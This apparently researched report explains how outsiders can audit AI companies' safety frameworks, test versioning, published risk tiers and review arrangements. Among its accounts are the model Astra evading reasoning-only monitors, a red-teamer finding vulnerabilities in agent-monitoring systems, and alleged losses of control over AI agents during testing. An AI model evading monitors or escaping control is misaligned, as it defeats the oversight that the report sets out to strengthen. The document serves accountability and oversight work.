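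That could be true, but an outsider cannot confirm it without a record of the training done after the tests. The amount of extra training is not a reliable guide, since researchers have removed a model's refusals with a little fine-tuning. The auditor should check that the identifier of the tested version matches that of the released one. If they differ, the developer should repeat at least the tests that the release decision depended on.

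OpenAI's 2026 framework allows "lighter-touch" tests when the company updates a model. These make sense for small changes, but small changes can add up, so testers should compare each update with the last fully tested version, not just with the previous update.

### Late reports and missing findings

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the model card, which reports the model's test results, about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. Publishing the report late prevents outsiders from raising a problem before the public has the model, though it doesn't show that the tests themselves were late.

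An auditor should first check what the company promised. Anthropic, for example, publishes its full risk reports every three to six months rather than with each model, so a release without one doesn't break its policy. But the company must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed.

Sometimes the report appears on time but leaves out a finding. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes another complaint by the Midas Project, published after Astra's release. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with SB 53, sets risk tiers for hacking, weapons and loss of control, and outlines an approach to manipulation that is still exploratory. OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or Astra.

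OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law and pointed to the assessments it had published under its older Preparedness Framework. But according to the Midas Project, that framework does not include an assessment of loss of control.

The exact wording gives OpenAI some defence, because OpenAI promises to estimate risks using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. But the missing tier matters for Astra, because it isn't obvious whether the model reaches the middle tier. That tier describes a model that can do complex work about as well as an expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. In some of OpenAI's tests, Astra evaded monitors that could read only its reasoning, but usually not those that could also see its actions. An auditor should ask for the full model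 report, in which OpenAI may have recorded a tier that it did not publish.

### When "sufficient" has no definition

Some rules are too vague for anyone to show that a company broke them. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless further measures "sufficiently minimize risk". OpenAI published this framework more than a year after critics objected to similar wording in its Preparedness Framework, but still did not state how much risk would be acceptable.

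OpenAI says that no single test is decisive and that it makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence, including how reliable each test is. This fairly describes how experts work, but it gives an auditor no standard to apply.

OpenAI promises to document why it considers each model's risks acceptable and to include foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. An auditor can ask for those conditions and check whether any of them has since occurred. If the document lists none, OpenAI has broken a specific promise, even though "sufficiently" remains undefined.

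### How the published frameworks score

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published all 780 scores, each with their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so companies and critics can challenge individual scores.

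Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. The scores measure the share of practices on a demanding list that each company had promised to follow, not how safe the company is. The list is based on older industries, which have had decades to develop those practices.

A company that copied the best competitor's practice on each criterion would score 54 percent, so most companies could improve a lot without inventing anything. The gap between the median and this combined score was widest for governance, where the median was 20 percent and the combined score was 75 percent. Companies don't need a scientific breakthrough to appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor, but the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit.

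Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and that most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major actions like pausing development. They concluded that the frameworks were better suited to helping companies improve their own practices than to letting outsiders hold them to account.

An important limitation of the study, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, is that they scored companies' written commitments, which the companies may not follow. A company that promised a strict hold on release and ignored it could score higher than one that kept a more modest promise.

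In a December 2025 comparison of twelve policies, METR found that eight set conditions for halting development and seven addressed full elicitation of a model's capabilities during testing. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft were the only six that did both. A condition for halting is much less useful without good elicitation, because weak tests may never trigger it. In February 2026, after the comparison, Anthropic rewrote its policy and narrowed the conditions under which it promises to pause.

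The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives newer scores. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Four of the indicators concern safety frameworks. The table compares the grades for that area with those in the 2025 index.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ | B− |
| **OpenAI** | C+ | C+ |
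| **Google DeepMind** | C+ | C |
| **Meta** | D+ | C− |
| **xAI** | D+ | D |
| **Z.ai** | D− | D− |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | F | D− |
| **DeepSeek** | F | F |
| **Mistral** | Not graded | F |

Between the two editions, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Its grade still went up, although the index recommended reversing that change. The index praised the detail in Anthropic's framework and its commitment to third-party audits. A good grade can therefore reflect a well-documented policy that is less likely to hold back a model. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight each expert gave to the dropped promise. The July grades also don't account for the break-ins disclosed that summer or Astra's release.

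### Who can check, and what they can do

No single kind of checker has full access, real independence and the power to stop a release.

| Checker | Access | Independence | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Internal officer** | Almost everything | Low, since the company employs them | Can block a release if the company's rules allow it |
| **Paid auditor** | Whatever the contract or law provides | Moderate, since the company usually chooses and pays them | Can report a breach, but rarely stop a release |
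| **Independent reviewer** | Whatever the company shares | Higher, if free of financial and personal ties | Can criticise the company publicly |
| **Government body** | Whatever it can negotiate or compel | High towards the company, but open to political pressure | Can sometimes delay a release or sue |
| **Whistleblower** | Whatever their job lets them see | Depends on protection from retaliation | Can alert the board, the authorities or the public |

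Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions under it and receives reports that someone has broken it. The officer could therefore be asked to judge a complaint about their own decision. To reduce this conflict of interest, Anthropic lets staff report to an executive who does not answer to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

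Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The review covers procedures and not "substantive outcomes", so the auditor could confirm that the right people signed a risk report on time without considering whether its argument was convincing. Paid audits may soon become more common. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force had given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. That deadline does not by itself determine what the auditors will be allowed to see.

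### Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers

Anthropic has separate rules for experts who review the substance of its risk reports. Reviewers must understand how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead, and must have reasons to be candid. Reviewers, their superiors and their organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers and their superiors also cannot be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone who works there. Anthropic consults its board about the choice of reviewers, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it.

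The reviewers receive the risk report with only legally necessary redactions. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, covering the quality of the reasoning, any disagreements, and whether the public version leaves out too much. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic handled the review. These are good terms, but an auditor should check that each review used them. For example, Anthropic kept a veto over publication of METR's October 2026 review.

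The rules on independence allow reviewers to have substantial financial and social ties to AI companies. Anthropic advises against choosing a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, so a firm that earned 90 percent of its revenue from AI companies could still qualify. The rules also allow close friendships, so they do not resolve the objection that METR's staff have social ties with people at the companies they review. Excluding everyone with friends in such a small field might leave few qualified reviewers, but they could at least disclose those friendships.

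The timing of external review is a more serious weakness. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk report and any plans that depend on it before sending the report to the board and the Trust. External reviewers get it within a week of then, so their criticism may arrive more than a month after the executives' decision. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete external reviews before the board and the Trust consider the report, but those reviews would still come after the executives' approval.

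A full review is mandatory only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model has passed that threshold. The Trust can request a review in other cases, which gives it a way to correct a bad decision by Anthropic's executives.

METR has sometimes had much closer access than a reader of reports would get. In a test published in March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. An auditor who only read Anthropic's description of those systems could easily have missed them.

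### Governments and whistleblowers

Governments can also restrict or suspend a release. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, so that officials could assess its capabilities. The company released the model to the public on 9 July. The US Commerce Department had already ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, within days of the model's release in June. But the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating such models, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether officials apply the same standard to every company.

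Even investigators with legal authority may not get the information they need. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

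The complaint also shows why raw records matter. In July, OpenAI said its security team had noticed the unusual activity. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. These statements could both be true if OpenAI's staff saw the activity but didn't understand it. Timestamps on the security alerts and on staff messages about them would help establish whether that happened.

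Employees may know about such records long before an outsider can ask for them. Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches of its policy, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. The 2026 safety index rated Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but found that Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. An auditor should therefore ask how the company has treated people who complained, as well as what its policy promises them.

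Anthropic also shares each unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading. Until July 2026, it had promised to share the full report with all staff with regular clearance. It reduced the number to protect sensitive information as the company grew. That is a reasonable concern, but whoever chooses these employees also decides who can notice a misleading omission. The board could ask for the list to include people who worked on the tests or objected to the release.
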